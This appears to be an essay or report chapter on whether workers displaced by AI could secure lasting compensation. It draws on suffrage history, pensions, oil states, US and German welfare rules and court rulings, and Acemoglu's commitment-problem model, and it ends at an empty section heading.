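Waste is the share of national income that disappears because taxes discourage work and investment. Suppose average income is $100,000 and waste equals the square of the tax rate, so a 25 percent tax wastes 6.25 percent of national income. A driver who earns $50,000 does best with a 25 percent tax. She pays $12,500, gets $18,750 back and ends up with $56,250. If she loses her job and has no other income, she does best with a 50 percent tax, which gives her $25,000. Raising the rate further would add more waste than revenue.

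A displaced minority still needs the middle voter's support. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two societies, each with three groups of equal size. Incomes are 2, 3 and 7 in the first and 0, 4 and 8 in the second, so the average is 4 in both. The middle group votes for a redistributive tax when it earns 3 but has nothing to gain from one when it earns 4, so the poorest third of the second society get no help even though they have no income. Partial displacement could resemble the second society if AI took a third of the jobs and the people in the middle kept up with the average. If most of the gains went to a few owners of capital, the people in the middle would probably fall below the average and so have a reason to vote with the displaced.

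### What happened when more people could vote

The economic historian Peter Lindert studied social spending between 1880 and 1930, mostly in Europe and the Americas. He concluded that governments spent little on it before the twentieth century mainly because few people had a political voice. But countries that widened the vote were changing in other ways too. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tried to isolate the vote's effect using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could push a government to extend the vote for reasons unrelated to its own budget. They found that wider suffrage raised government spending relative to GDP in western Europe between 1820 and 1913. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this a big step forward, but warn that revolutions abroad might affect spending in ways other than through the vote.

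Changes within a single country are often easier to interpret. Acemoglu and colleagues' survey of the research includes these:

| Change in who could vote | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Southern US states stopped Black citizens from voting after Reconstruction | 10 to 23 percent fewer teachers per pupil in Black schools, and no significant change in white schools |
| US states gave women the vote | More health spending and far fewer infant deaths |
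| US states abolished poll taxes and literacy tests | More welfare spending, but no rise in other kinds |
| Brazil made voting easier for people who could not read | More health spending for the poor and fewer infant deaths |
| British towns extended the local vote to the middle class in the nineteenth century | Often less spending on public services, because the new voters paid the property taxes |

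Studies disagree on whether democracy affects public spending. Ricard Gil, Casey Mulligan and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared democracies with other countries and found no relationship between democracy and any policy they examined, including pensions. Acemoglu and colleagues call that result an outlier, though they find statistical problems in studies on both sides of the debate. They estimated what changed when a country became democratic, using data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010. In the long run, tax revenue rose by about 16 percent as a share of GDP, so a country that had collected 25 percent of GDP would end up collecting 29 percent. They found no reliable effect on inequality.

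One explanation is that the middle class spends the extra revenue on itself. Another is that rich people who lose formal power regain it by lobbying, influencing parties, or threatening to move their money abroad. Fear of capital flight seems to have limited redistribution in South Africa after apartheid, even though most of the new voters were poor. A government that taxed data centres to support displaced workers would face the same threat.

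An extra 4 percent of GDP is also small compared with what displaced workers might need. Compensating cognitive workers in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030 would take about 9 percent of GDP, and compensating workers for full displacement would take several times that. The historical estimate may be too low for the AI case, because it comes from countries where the middle voter usually still had an income from work. But no electorate is known to have raised taxes by 20 or 30 percent of GDP in a decade to support people without jobs.

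### Pensioners as voters without wages

Pensioners are the best reason to think that voters without jobs can do well. About four in five Americans over 65 have no paid work, and a strike by those who do would barely affect employers. Yet every rich democracy pays pensioners a great deal. According to the OECD, public pensions cost its members an average of nearly 8 percent of GDP in 2019, with about 7 percent in the United States, 13 percent in France and 16 percent in Italy. These figures exclude health care for the elderly. On average, people over 65 have nearly nine-tenths of the income of the population as a whole, and more than half of their income comes from the government.

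About three-quarters of American citizens over 65 voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* that Social Security itself helped make older Americans so politically active, by giving them more money, more free time and something to defend. If she is right, a generous scheme for displaced workers could lead its recipients to defend it once it was running.

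Votes can't be the whole explanation, though, because dictatorships pay pensions too. Pensioners also have several advantages that displaced workers might lack.

People think pensioners have earned their money by paying in. A displaced driver could make the same claim after twenty years of taxes, but a school leaver who never found a job could not. This difference may matter less than it seems, because voters have been generous about what counts as paying in. Ida May Fuller, the first American to receive a monthly Social Security cheque, paid $24.75 in contributions and collected $22,889 in benefits before she died in 1975.

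Pensioners' working children also have a reason to vote for pensions, since they would otherwise have to support their parents. Working relatives would help displaced workers in the same way as long as only some people were out of work. A nurse whose husband used to drive a bus, for example, has good reason to vote for his benefit. Under full displacement there would be no working relatives left, but the displaced would then be such a large majority that they would hardly need the extra votes.

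The pensioners' advantage that would be hardest to reproduce is that nearly everyone expects to grow old. A worker who pays for other people's pensions hopes to draw one herself. Workers might see support for people displaced by AI in the same way if they all thought they could be next. If translators lost their jobs and electricians felt safe, the electricians would have much less reason to pay. Voters have been far less generous to the unemployed, a group most people don't expect to be in for long. In most American states, unemployment benefits stop after 26 weeks. If AI displaced all workers, the people paying would be large owners of capital, who would never expect to need the money themselves.

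Voting doesn't protect even pensioners when the money comes from someone who doesn't answer to them. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the terms of a rescue loan, which included pension cuts. Their government accepted similar terms about a week later because it could not pay its bills without the lenders' money.

### Whether the vote rests on the threat of revolt

Germany introduced the first national old-age pension in 1889 under Otto von Bismarck, who was trying to win workers away from the socialists. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism survives its crises, points out that he did this while banning the socialists' party. Perhaps governments support people because they fear them rather than because those people can vote, and the vote itself was granted out of earlier fear.

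Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) developed the best-known version of this theory in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* to explain why nineteenth-century elites would share power with people who were likely to tax them. They argue that the rich needed a believable way to promise future redistribution. Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, and a successful revolt would be worth $3,000 a year to each of them, or $30,000 over the decade. If the rich offer each poor person $10,000 in the dangerous year, everybody knows they will offer nothing in the nine calm years that follow, so the poor do better by revolting. They do better still with a vote that lets them set taxes worth $3,500 a year to each of them, and the rich prefer this to losing everything.

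The timing of reforms fits the theory fairly well. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. Aidt and Jensen found that between 1820 and 1938, European governments tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was high.

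The theory is less discouraging about AI than it first appears. If the rich gave people the vote because it would outlast the threat of revolution, the vote should keep protecting people after that threat has gone. Western European governments have had little reason to fear revolution for decades, and they still spend far more on welfare than they did in 1900. But this protection lasts only if the vote is hard to take away, and Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, mention many military coups in Latin America that aimed to reduce redistribution.

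AI could make a coup easier, because coup leaders would need fewer soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Voters might also lose influence while elections continue, if the politicians they elect decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

Women's suffrage is a good reason to doubt that politicians respond to voters only out of fear. When American women won the vote nationally in 1920, hardly anyone expected them to overthrow the government, and about four in five had no paid job. Politicians still responded to them by spending more on health. Society did depend on these women to run households and raise children, and many had husbands who earned wages. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that votes can influence politicians without the threat of a strike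 or riot.

### Oil states, with and without elections

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, but some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025), like Kulveit and colleagues, use oil states as a warning. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that an autocrat funded by oil has no reason to look after ordinary people unless they threaten his hold on power.

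Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share supplied by AI companies rose towards those oil figures, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

Norway is a counterexample. Its government took a large part in oil production, taxed it heavily and put the proceeds into a public fund. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and that few countries can copy this. But rich democracies wouldn't have to copy it, because they too would be democracies before the new money arrived. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong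 democracies did not. The United States and Canada also stayed democratic through their resource booms, and Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. These findings suggest that oil money mostly strengthens whatever kind of government a country already has.

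The comparison with Norway is weak because Norwegians work. Even with the oil fund, most of the national budget still comes from taxes on people and businesses, and Norwegians staff the ministries, the police and the army. Norway is therefore good evidence that voters can control a windfall while the state still needs them, but it doesn't show what happens once the state can do without them.

The Gulf monarchies are almost the reverse case, since they support their citizens generously without letting them choose the government. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) ask why some oil-rich rulers provide such support and others don't. They compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person each year between 1995 and 2014, and both were very poor in 1971. By 2010, child deaths had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but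 only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle controls the oil money.

Oman's rulers began providing public services because they feared rebellion. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered in the 1960s, spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they educated the people. A rebellion in the south had turned into a Marxist movement seeking to take over the whole country. In July 1970, after a second group attacked targets in the north, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Qaboos began providing schools, clinics and water within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and schools increased from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept increasing military spending, which he could afford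 because of the oil.

Eibl and Hertog find the same pattern in data from many countries. In oil states where an organised movement threatened to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because rulers can't buy off people who want to leave. In countries without oil, threats did not reliably produce better services, since rulers had less to spend. AI wealth would give rulers more to spend, as oil did.

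Drago and Laine doubt that displaced workers could follow Oman's example, because a ruler can go back to repression once people calm down, and because AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make a revolt hopeless in the first place. The doubt about revolt is hard to answer, but the fear that support would end with the threat fits Oman less well. Qaboos had defeated the rebels by 1976, and public services kept improving for decades afterwards. Eibl and Hertog think that welfare systems tend to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around, but this assumes that rulers still have something to fear from united opponents. Gulf rulers plainly had that fear in early 2011, when protests spread across the Arab world and Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced more than $100 billion of new spending within two months. More recently, Gulf governments have cut subsidies and introduced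 taxes to reduce their deficits, and their citizens can't vote them out for it.

### What voters and politicians wanted in 2026

In democracies, politicians have so far shown little interest in paying displaced workers. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Less than 1 percent of the speeches mentioned AI and work together. Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2 percent were about investing in AI and helping firms adopt it, 21.8 percent about regulation and 20.6 percent about training. Only 2.3 percent were about compensation, and almost all of those came from the left. Radical-right parties, which tend to do well among workers at risk from automation, mostly sided with the parties that want faster adoption.

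In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political economist Andrew Hall argues that people win social contracts by fighting for them, and that powerful groups don't hand them out in advance. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikers, from the populist senator Huey Long and from the Townsend movement, which demanded pensions for everyone over 60. On this view, the public wealth funds and other schemes that AI companies have proposed are an opening offer, made before there is an opponent to bargain with. The Townsend movement is encouraging for displaced workers because its members, mostly too old to strike, relied on organisation and votes.

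Hall expects a real backlash in the United States if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and people clearly blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a 2-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates also come from periods when unemployment usually rose as the economy shrank, whereas AI could destroy jobs during a boom. That could make voters angrier but also harder to satisfy, because the rich would have more money than ever to spend on resisting taxes. When Roosevelt taxed the rich, they had already lost heavily in the Depression.

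The backlash could spread well beyond people who had lost their jobs. Hall cites research in which voters judged the economy partly by what was happening to people like themselves. An electrician whose daughter can't find office work might therefore vote with the displaced, and votes like that would help the displaced long before they were a majority.

Polls suggest that many Americans would already support payments, though not very firmly. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69 percent of 849 people backed an unnamed senator's proposal to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. When another 841 people were told that the senator was Bernie Sanders, 64 percent backed it, including 48 percent of Republicans. But most supporters were only somewhat in favour, and the published answers include no option for people who weren't sure. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers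 to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate poll from that month, which asked people to tick the AI policies they would ask politicians to adopt. A tax that pays a dividend was the most popular choice, but only 39.9 percent ticked it. In May, Hall noted that AI was not among the twenty issues Americans cared about most, and even a popular proposal can fail if few people would change their vote over it.

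Opposition to data centres is louder. Chueri and Törnberg mention that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new ones. Graham Platner, who was running for the Senate in Maine, said he would support "anything" that slowed the construction of data centres. Hall finds it plausible that much of this opposition comes from people who don't want large buildings near their homes and has little to do with AI itself.

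Hall reviewed three years of state bills on AI and found them modest and mostly about specific matters such as child safety and schools. In the bills about work, Democrats mainly proposed limits on how employers could use AI to monitor, hire or fire people, while Republicans mainly proposed workforce planning and collecting data on lost jobs. Sanders introduced his much more radical wealth fund bill a month after Hall wrote. Hall expects harsher demands once many people have lost their jobs, including bans on AI in particular industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and far heavier taxes than AI companies have suggested.

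All of this is weak evidence about how much power voters would have without jobs, because the American government still gets most of its revenue from taxing people's incomes. Refusing a data centre is also much easier than collecting a tax from its owner, who can build in the next county.

But the power to refuse construction could give voters leverage that doesn't depend on having a job. AI companies need land, power lines and planning permission, and in many places they can't get them without local consent. A town could ask a good price for its consent, as the Irish landlords did in 1903. It could ask for a yearly payment to its residents, for example, and a displaced driver's vote would count as much as anyone's. The town would have the most bargaining power before construction began, and it would need neighbouring towns to hold out for the same terms.

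## Judging how far welfare systems and legal rights protect people

A displaced bus driver could seek help from schemes that already exist. Rich countries have offices that pay the unemployed, laws that set out who qualifies and courts that hear appeals. These systems can also move fast. In spring 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the American economy, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and approved one-off payments for most households. Within about a month, the Treasury had made more than 80 million of those payments. The handloom weavers petitioned Parliament for years and got nothing comparable.

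But the $600 supplement lasted only four months, and the permanent system is designed for people who will soon find another job.

### What an American driver would receive

Suppose a single 45-year-old driver with no children earns $50,000 a year and loses her job to driving software. American unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, according to Dynan and colleagues. She would get about $2,080 a month for six months if her state's cap is high enough, but in 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week, normally for 12 weeks. No state requires her to prove that software took her job, whereas applicants for Trade Adjustment Assistance had to prove that imports had taken theirs.

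Her health insurance probably came from her employer. She can keep it for up to 18 months by paying the full premium, which averaged almost $780 a month for a single worker in 2025. A subsidised plan from a government marketplace would usually cost her less.

Her cash support ends in the seventh month, because the United States has no general federal cash benefit for healthy adults without children. She can get up to about $300 a month in food aid, but normally for only three months in any three years unless she works or trains for 80 hours a month. She would also qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people, in the 40 states that have extended it. From January 2027, federal law requires most adults in her position to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep that coverage.

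Long spells without work would also reduce her pension. Social Security bases pensions on a worker's 35 highest-earning years, so if she started at 22 and never works again, 12 of the 35 years would count as zero. Under the 2026 formula, ignoring wage growth, her pension would fall from about $2,080 a month to $1,620. She would also lose Social Security's disability coverage about five years after her last job.

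### What a German driver would receive

Now suppose a German driver, also 45 and single, takes home €2,400 a month. If she loses her job, unemployment insurance pays 60 percent of that, or €1,440 (67 percent if she has a child), according to betanet's *Arbeitslosengeld*, a guide to German social law. The employment agency also pays her health, long-term care and pension contributions. According to a leaflet from the agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), she needs 12 insured months in the last 30 to qualify, and 24 in the last five years to get a full year of benefit. Workers aged 58 and over can get two years.

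After that she moves to means-tested basic support, which has no time limit. It includes a flat monthly amount, rent, heating and social insurance contributions (betanet, *Grundsicherungsgeld*, 2026). The flat amount for a single adult is €563 (tuenews, 2026). If her rent and heating come to €650, she has €1,213 a month, only €227 less than before.

Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Wichtige Hinweise im Zusammenhang mit der Geltung des Merkblattes SGB II* (2026) sets out the stricter conditions that took effect in July 2026. A person in her forties can keep €12,500 of savings, so a driver with €30,000 would have to spend €17,500 before getting support. The jobcentre can cut the flat amount by 30 percent for three months if she drops out of a training course without good reason. If she refuses a suitable job that is actually available, she can lose all of it for up to two months. People who miss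 three appointments in a row lose the flat amount, and eventually the money for their rent as well if the jobcentre still can't reach them.

| Time since losing the job | American driver | German driver |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | About $2,080 a month, less in states with low caps | €1,440 a month |
| Months 7–9 | Up to about $300 a month of food aid | €1,440 a month |
| Months 10–12 | No cash, and no food aid without work or training | €1,440 a month |
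| From month 13 | The same | €563 a month plus rent and heating, once her savings are low enough |
| Health cover | Her own premium or a subsidised plan, then Medicaid in most states | Included with both benefits |
| Pension | Years without earnings lower it | Contributions continue for 12 months, then stop |

The German driver's pension contributions are lower in the first year than before, according to Deutsche Rentenversicherung's *Was für die Rente gilt*. Time on basic support adds nothing to her pension and, according to betanet, doesn't count towards the 45 years needed for one kind of early pension.

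### Rights that assume there are jobs

A school leaver who never finds work cannot claim unemployment insurance in either country, though in Germany she can still get the flat amount and her rent. In the United States, much of the help for poor families goes only to people with earnings. The Earned Income Tax Credit, one of the largest such programmes, pays nothing to households without earnings, and families must earn more than $2,500 a year before they can receive any of the child tax credit as cash. Under full displacement, these programmes would pay almost nobody when most families needed them. Work requirements would cause the same problem unless governments let huge numbers of people meet them by volunteering or studying.

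The money also comes largely from wages. Social Security relies on a payroll tax. Officials expect its reserves to run out in the early 2030s, and benefits would then fall automatically by about 22 percent, according to the Cato Institute (2026). If payroll tax revenue were a quarter lower than expected by then, the cut would be about 40 percent. Congress would probably act first, as it did when the reserves nearly ran out in 1983. But Douglas Elmendorf, who used to run the Congressional Budget Office and wrote the fiscal scenarios with Dynan and Sheiner, told The Center Square in July that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effects on taxes and spending.

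### Benefits that fall behind a growing economy

Faster growth would make many American benefits smaller relative to everyone else's income. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario where everyone gains from AI, 30 points of the 39-point improvement in federal debt come from spending growing more slowly than the economy.

A new Social Security pension reflects how much wages rose over the retiree's career, but after she retires it rises only with prices. If her pension starts at half of the average income, and that average grows 1.5 percent a year after inflation, her pension will be worth 37 percent of the average after 20 years. With 5 percent growth, it would be worth 19 percent. She could buy as much as before, except where richer people had bid up the price of things like housing. If the gains from AI went to owners of capital and wages stood still, even new pensions would fall behind the economy,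 because they follow wages.

Medicaid would shrink because fewer people would be poor enough to qualify, but not if the gains went only to the rich. Spending on the federal programmes that Congress funds each year, such as education and transport, would fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056.

Part of this lag comes from how the Congressional Budget Office makes its projections. For example, it holds Medicare spending fixed for the first ten years when it models faster growth. In practice Congress has kept most kinds of spending steady relative to GDP, so the lag may never fully appear. Where it does, it helps recipients in one way, because taxpayers have less reason to cut a benefit that costs them a smaller share of their income each year.

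### Whether recipients can defend their benefits

The best-known evidence that welfare programmes last is in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) by the political scientist Paul Pierson. It examines the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who both wanted to shrink the welfare state, held power for most of the decade. Most programmes survived. Politicians who cut benefits get more blame than thanks, because the people affected lose a lot and notice at once, while each taxpayer gains a little and hardly notices. When Reagan proposed lower pensions for people who retired early, the Senate voted 96–0 against it.

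Thatcher had more success with public housing. Her government sold about a million council homes to their tenants at large discounts. This was in effect a buyout, and the tenants who took it had no reason to defend the old system. Unemployment benefits also did badly in both countries. Unemployed people are hard to organise, partly because most of them soon find work. Permanent displacement could change that by creating a large group with a lasting interest in the same benefit.

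Later research is less reassuring. Total spending can stay high because more people need help, so the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme looked instead at how much of a worker's pay benefits replaced. Between 1975 and 1995, they found substantial cuts in many of the 18 rich countries they studied, with some of the largest in Britain. In 1996, the United States replaced its main cash benefit for poor families with a fixed grant to the states. Cash aid reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children that year, but about 21 by 2020.

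Germany sharply cut support for the long-term unemployed while unemployment was high. Until the end of 2004, people whose unemployment insurance had run out could draw further aid linked to their old pay, with no time limit. The Hartz IV law replaced this aid with a flat amount plus rent, despite large street protests.

The German reform of 2026 fits Pierson's account much better. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised to save €5 billion a year. A Bundestag motion from critics who wanted deeper cuts puts the expected saving at €136 million over 2026 to 2029, less than 1 percent of four years' savings at the promised rate. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Mehr Druck, mehr Sanktionen* (2026) also describes a plan for large savings that turned mainly into a reorganisation.

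In 2025, the US Congress cut Medicaid by roughly $900 billion over ten years and food aid by almost $190 billion. It did not cut Social Security pensions, which voters tend to see as earned. A displaced 45-year-old driver would depend mostly on the programmes that Congress cut.

### How England cut relief in 1834

England had a national system of poor relief long before most countries. From 1601, each parish taxed local property to support its poor. If the parish officers refused to help someone, a magistrate could order them to pay. By the early nineteenth century, many parishes in the rural south were also supplementing low wages by an amount that depended on the price of bread and the size of the worker's family.

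Farm labourers were losing winter work to threshing machines, and they destroyed hundreds of the machines in 1830. Handloom weavers' earnings were already far below their peak. Yet in 1834 a royal commission blamed much of the poverty on relief itself, arguing that it encouraged people to be idle and employers to pay badly. Parliament agreed and passed the Poor Law Amendment Act that year. The Act grouped parishes into unions under a central commission and took away most of the magistrates' power to order relief. The new commission wanted able-bodied people to get help only inside a workhouse, where life was supposed to be worse than it was for the poorest labourer outside.

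Spending on relief fell from about £6.3 million in 1834 to about £4 million in 1837, partly because of good harvests. In the northern textile towns, crowds resisted the new system, and local officials kept paying many people at home because no workhouse could hold everyone who lost work in a slump. Across the country, most recipients still got relief outside the workhouse.

The 1834 Poor Law reform shows that a government can cut a well-established system just when machines are making more people depend on it. But the Reform Act of 1832 had recently given the vote to many of the middle-class ratepayers who paid for relief, and to very few of the labourers and weavers who received it. A similar cut would be harder to pass today because recipients can vote. It would be easiest during partial displacement, while there were still enough jobs for taxpayers to believe that anyone could find one.

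### American benefits are not property

Courts protect benefit recipients against changes in the law much less than many recipients probably expect. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes from 1936 until he retired in 1955, according to the Cato Institute. The government deported him a year later because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension of $55.60 a month under a 1954 law. Nestor sued, arguing that his contributions had given him a property right to the pension.

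Nestor lost the case, *Flemming v. Nestor*, by five votes to four, according to Oyez, a database of court cases. The Supreme Court of the United States, in *SSCD 60-1. Termination of Benefits Because of Deportation; Constitutionality of Section 202(n)* (1960), rejected the comparison between Social Security and a private annuity. The buyer of an annuity has a contract and gets what she paid for, whereas a Social Security pension depends on a worker's record of earnings, not on how much tax she paid. The original Social Security Act also reserved Congress's right to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision". The majority thought that giving workers property rights in their benefits would deprive the system of the flexibility it needed as economic conditions changed.

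The ruling still bars Congress from withdrawing benefits in a way that is "patently arbitrary" and has no rational justification, but saving money is nearly always a rational reason. American courts are stricter about how officials treat individuals. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a welfare recipient a hearing before they stop her payments. A driver can use that hearing to challenge a mistake, but she isn't owed one if Congress cuts the benefit for everyone, because in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) the court held that the legislative process was all the process recipients were owed.

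### Germany's guaranteed minimum

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, went much further in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010), which derived a right to a minimum standard of living from the constitution's protection of human dignity and its principle of the social welfare state. Several families had challenged the Hartz IV benefit, which began in 2005 at €345 a month for a single adult and €207 for a child under 14. The minimum covers food, clothing, housing, heating and health care, along with some participation in social, cultural and political life. Parliament has to provide it through a law that gives each person in need an enforceable claim, so charity would not be enough.

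The judges did not set an amount, because the constitution contains no figure. They asked two questions, which have very different force:

- Is the benefit evidently too low? The judges intervene only in clear cases, and they did not find these amounts evidently insufficient.
- Did parliament calculate it properly? Here the benefit failed. Parliament had departed from its own method without good reason, and had set the child's rate at 60 percent of the adult's without finding out what children need.

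The court gave parliament until the end of 2010 to correct the law and left the old rates in force until then. Parliament's recalculation raised the adult rate by €5 a month. In 2014 the court accepted the revised benefits and stressed that judges should intervene only when parliament's approach is clearly defective, according to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*.

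The right has still limited what governments can do. In 2012 the court found benefits for asylum seekers evidently too low, because they had not risen since 1993 while prices had gone up by more than 30 percent. In 2019 it struck down cuts of more than 30 percent for people who broke jobcentre rules, but it left room for a complete cut when somebody refuses a suitable job that is actually available. The 2026 reform follows those limits closely, with 30 percent cuts and a separate rule for refusing an available job. taz's *Grundsicherung löst Bürgergeld ab* (2026) reports that the Left party is considering a legal challenge anyway.

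Germany has also kept the flat amount at €563 since January 2024. In *Grundsicherung*, Bertram (2026) asks whether yet another freeze is constitutional. The 2010 judgment requires parliament to respond promptly when prices rise, but the courts have recently given parliament wide discretion. Bertram (2026) reports in *Bundessozialgericht* that the Federal Social Court upheld the earlier rate of €446 against a recipient who said it was too low, but also held that officials may not automatically refuse requests to cover extra needs.

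The 2010 judgment requires the minimum to reflect society's stage of development and current living conditions. This is the most promising part of the judgment for a country with AI wealth, which would have to provide more than bare survival. But the judgment guarantees only a minimum. Later in 2010 the same court let stand the abolition of the older aid linked to past wages, so a displaced driver has a constitutional right to a home and food but not to anything like her old pay.

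### Why property is safer than a benefit

Suppose an American driver owns $100,000 of shares and expects government benefits worth $100,000 over the rest of her life. The Constitution requires the government to pay her what the shares are worth if it takes them for public use, but it doesn't require any compensation if Congress repeals the benefits.

Courts can protect a driver's shares by ordering the government not to seize them, or to pay for them if it does. To protect her welfare benefit, they would have to order the government to keep spending, and so to keep taxing other people or cut something else. Judges usually think elected politicians should make such decisions. Shareholders also have powerful allies, because seizing one driver's shares would frighten other investors, whereas a cut to her benefit would mainly worry people who receive the same benefit.

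The legal form of a payment can matter more than its purpose. In 1933, during the Depression, Congress tried to save money by cancelling insurance policies it had sold to soldiers in the First World War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lynch v. United States* (1934) that the policies were contracts, and therefore property, which the government could not cancel just to save money. Congress could still withdraw veterans' pensions, because these were legally gifts.

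German law gives some benefits partial protection. The Constitutional Court treats pensions and unemployment insurance as a form of property because workers helped pay for them, but parliament can still reduce them for good public reasons. In 2006 it cut the maximum duration of unemployment insurance benefits from 32 months to 18, and later raised it to 24. Means-tested support does not count as property.

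Property rights also offer little defence against taxes, as Britain's peers found. If the government signed a contract to pay a displaced driver $15,000 a year, Congress would find the contract much harder to cancel than a benefit of the same size, but it could still tax the income.

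## Making compensation binding before leverage is lost

A displaced bus driver can no longer strike. If the government broke a signed contract to compensate the driver, the driver would have to sue in the government's own courts, under laws that its legislature can change. Economists call this a commitment problem. The government can't make a believable promise, because it will later gain by breaking the promise and nobody can force it to pay.

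The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely and sign enforceable contracts will agree on whatever produces the most in total. If a factory's smoke costs the neighbours $100 and a filter costs $40, somebody will pay for the filter, whether or not the law allows the smoke. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) asks why politics doesn't work this way. North and South Korea both had incomes of about $770 a person in 1950, but half a century later the North's was $1,183 and the South's was $12,152. A North Korea with the South's institutions could afford to pay its present leaders very well for giving up power.

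Acemoglu's explanation is that neither side can bind itself, because no outside body enforces contracts against the state the way the state enforces private ones. Rulers who stay in power can't credibly promise not to use it for their own benefit later. Rulers who give it up can't count on the promised payments, because they can no longer enforce the deal.

In a simplified version of Acemoglu's model, a farmer can grow $100 of wheat in an open field or $50 in a hidden one that the ruler can't tax. If the ruler took only $30, the farmer would use the open field and keep $70, and both would gain. But after the harvest the ruler can take all $100. The farmer expects this and uses the hidden field, so the ruler gets nothing. A binding limit on the tax would solve the problem. So would a binding promise by the farmer to pay a ruler who steps down.

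Repeated dealing can partly replace a binding promise. A ruler who seizes the harvest gets $100 once and nothing afterwards, because the farmer goes back to the hidden field. A secure ruler who values each year's money 5 percent less than the previous year's values taking $30 every year at $600, and so keeps the promise. A ruler with an even chance of losing power each year values the same payments at only $57, and so seizes the harvest.

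Displacement removes the farmer's means of punishing the ruler. If robots grow the wheat, a ruler who breaks the promise still gets a harvest next year. A rich economy can also make breaking the promise more tempting. In Acemoglu's model, a deal may need wasteful taxes to keep the harvest small enough that the ruler keeps his word. This danger applies to promises of a share of national income but not to promises of a fixed sum, because breaking those saves the payer the same amount however rich the country gets.

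### What a larger gain changes

Suppose a region's bus drivers can still block driving software by striking, and that losing their jobs would cost them $30 million in total. The people who gain from the software can raise $15 million to pay them now. Once the software is running, the drivers can still extract $10 million, perhaps through their votes. The winners will also give away 1 percent of their gain out of goodwill. The drivers can therefore expect:

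Package = payment now + what leverage extracts later + goodwill rate × total gain

If the winners gain $100 million, the package is 15 + 10 + 1 = $26 million, and the drivers should refuse. If the winners gain $1 billion, it is 15 + 10 + 10 = $35 million, and they should accept. Even the smaller gain would cover the drivers' $30 million loss and leave the winners $70 million, so the change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. The deal still fails in that case because the drivers can't rely on getting the last $4 million.

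The table shows how the package changes with the drivers' remaining leverage and the winners' goodwill. The payment now is always $15 million.

| Leverage later | Goodwill | Package if the gain is $100 million | If it is $1 billion | If it is $10 billion | Smallest gain that covers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $26 million | $35 million | $125 million | $500 million |
| None | 1% | $16 million | $25 million | $115 million | $1.5 billion |
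| $10 million | 0.1% | $25.1 million | $26 million | $35 million | $5 billion |
| None | 0.1% | $15.1 million | $16 million | $25 million | $15 billion |
| $10 million | None | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million | No gain is enough |
| $15 million | None | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |

In this example, abundance helps the drivers only through the winners' goodwill. Without that goodwill, no amount of growth would make up the missing $5 million, but a little more leverage would.

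Goodwill may well grow with wealth. Americans have given roughly 2 percent of GDP to charity for decades, even as the economy grew several times over. But much of that money goes to churches, universities and hospitals, and donors choose who gets it. Goodwill is also the part of the package that drivers can't enforce. If the winners gain $1 billion and then change their minds about giving, the drivers are left with $25 million and can't get their jobs back.

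### Promises in a laboratory

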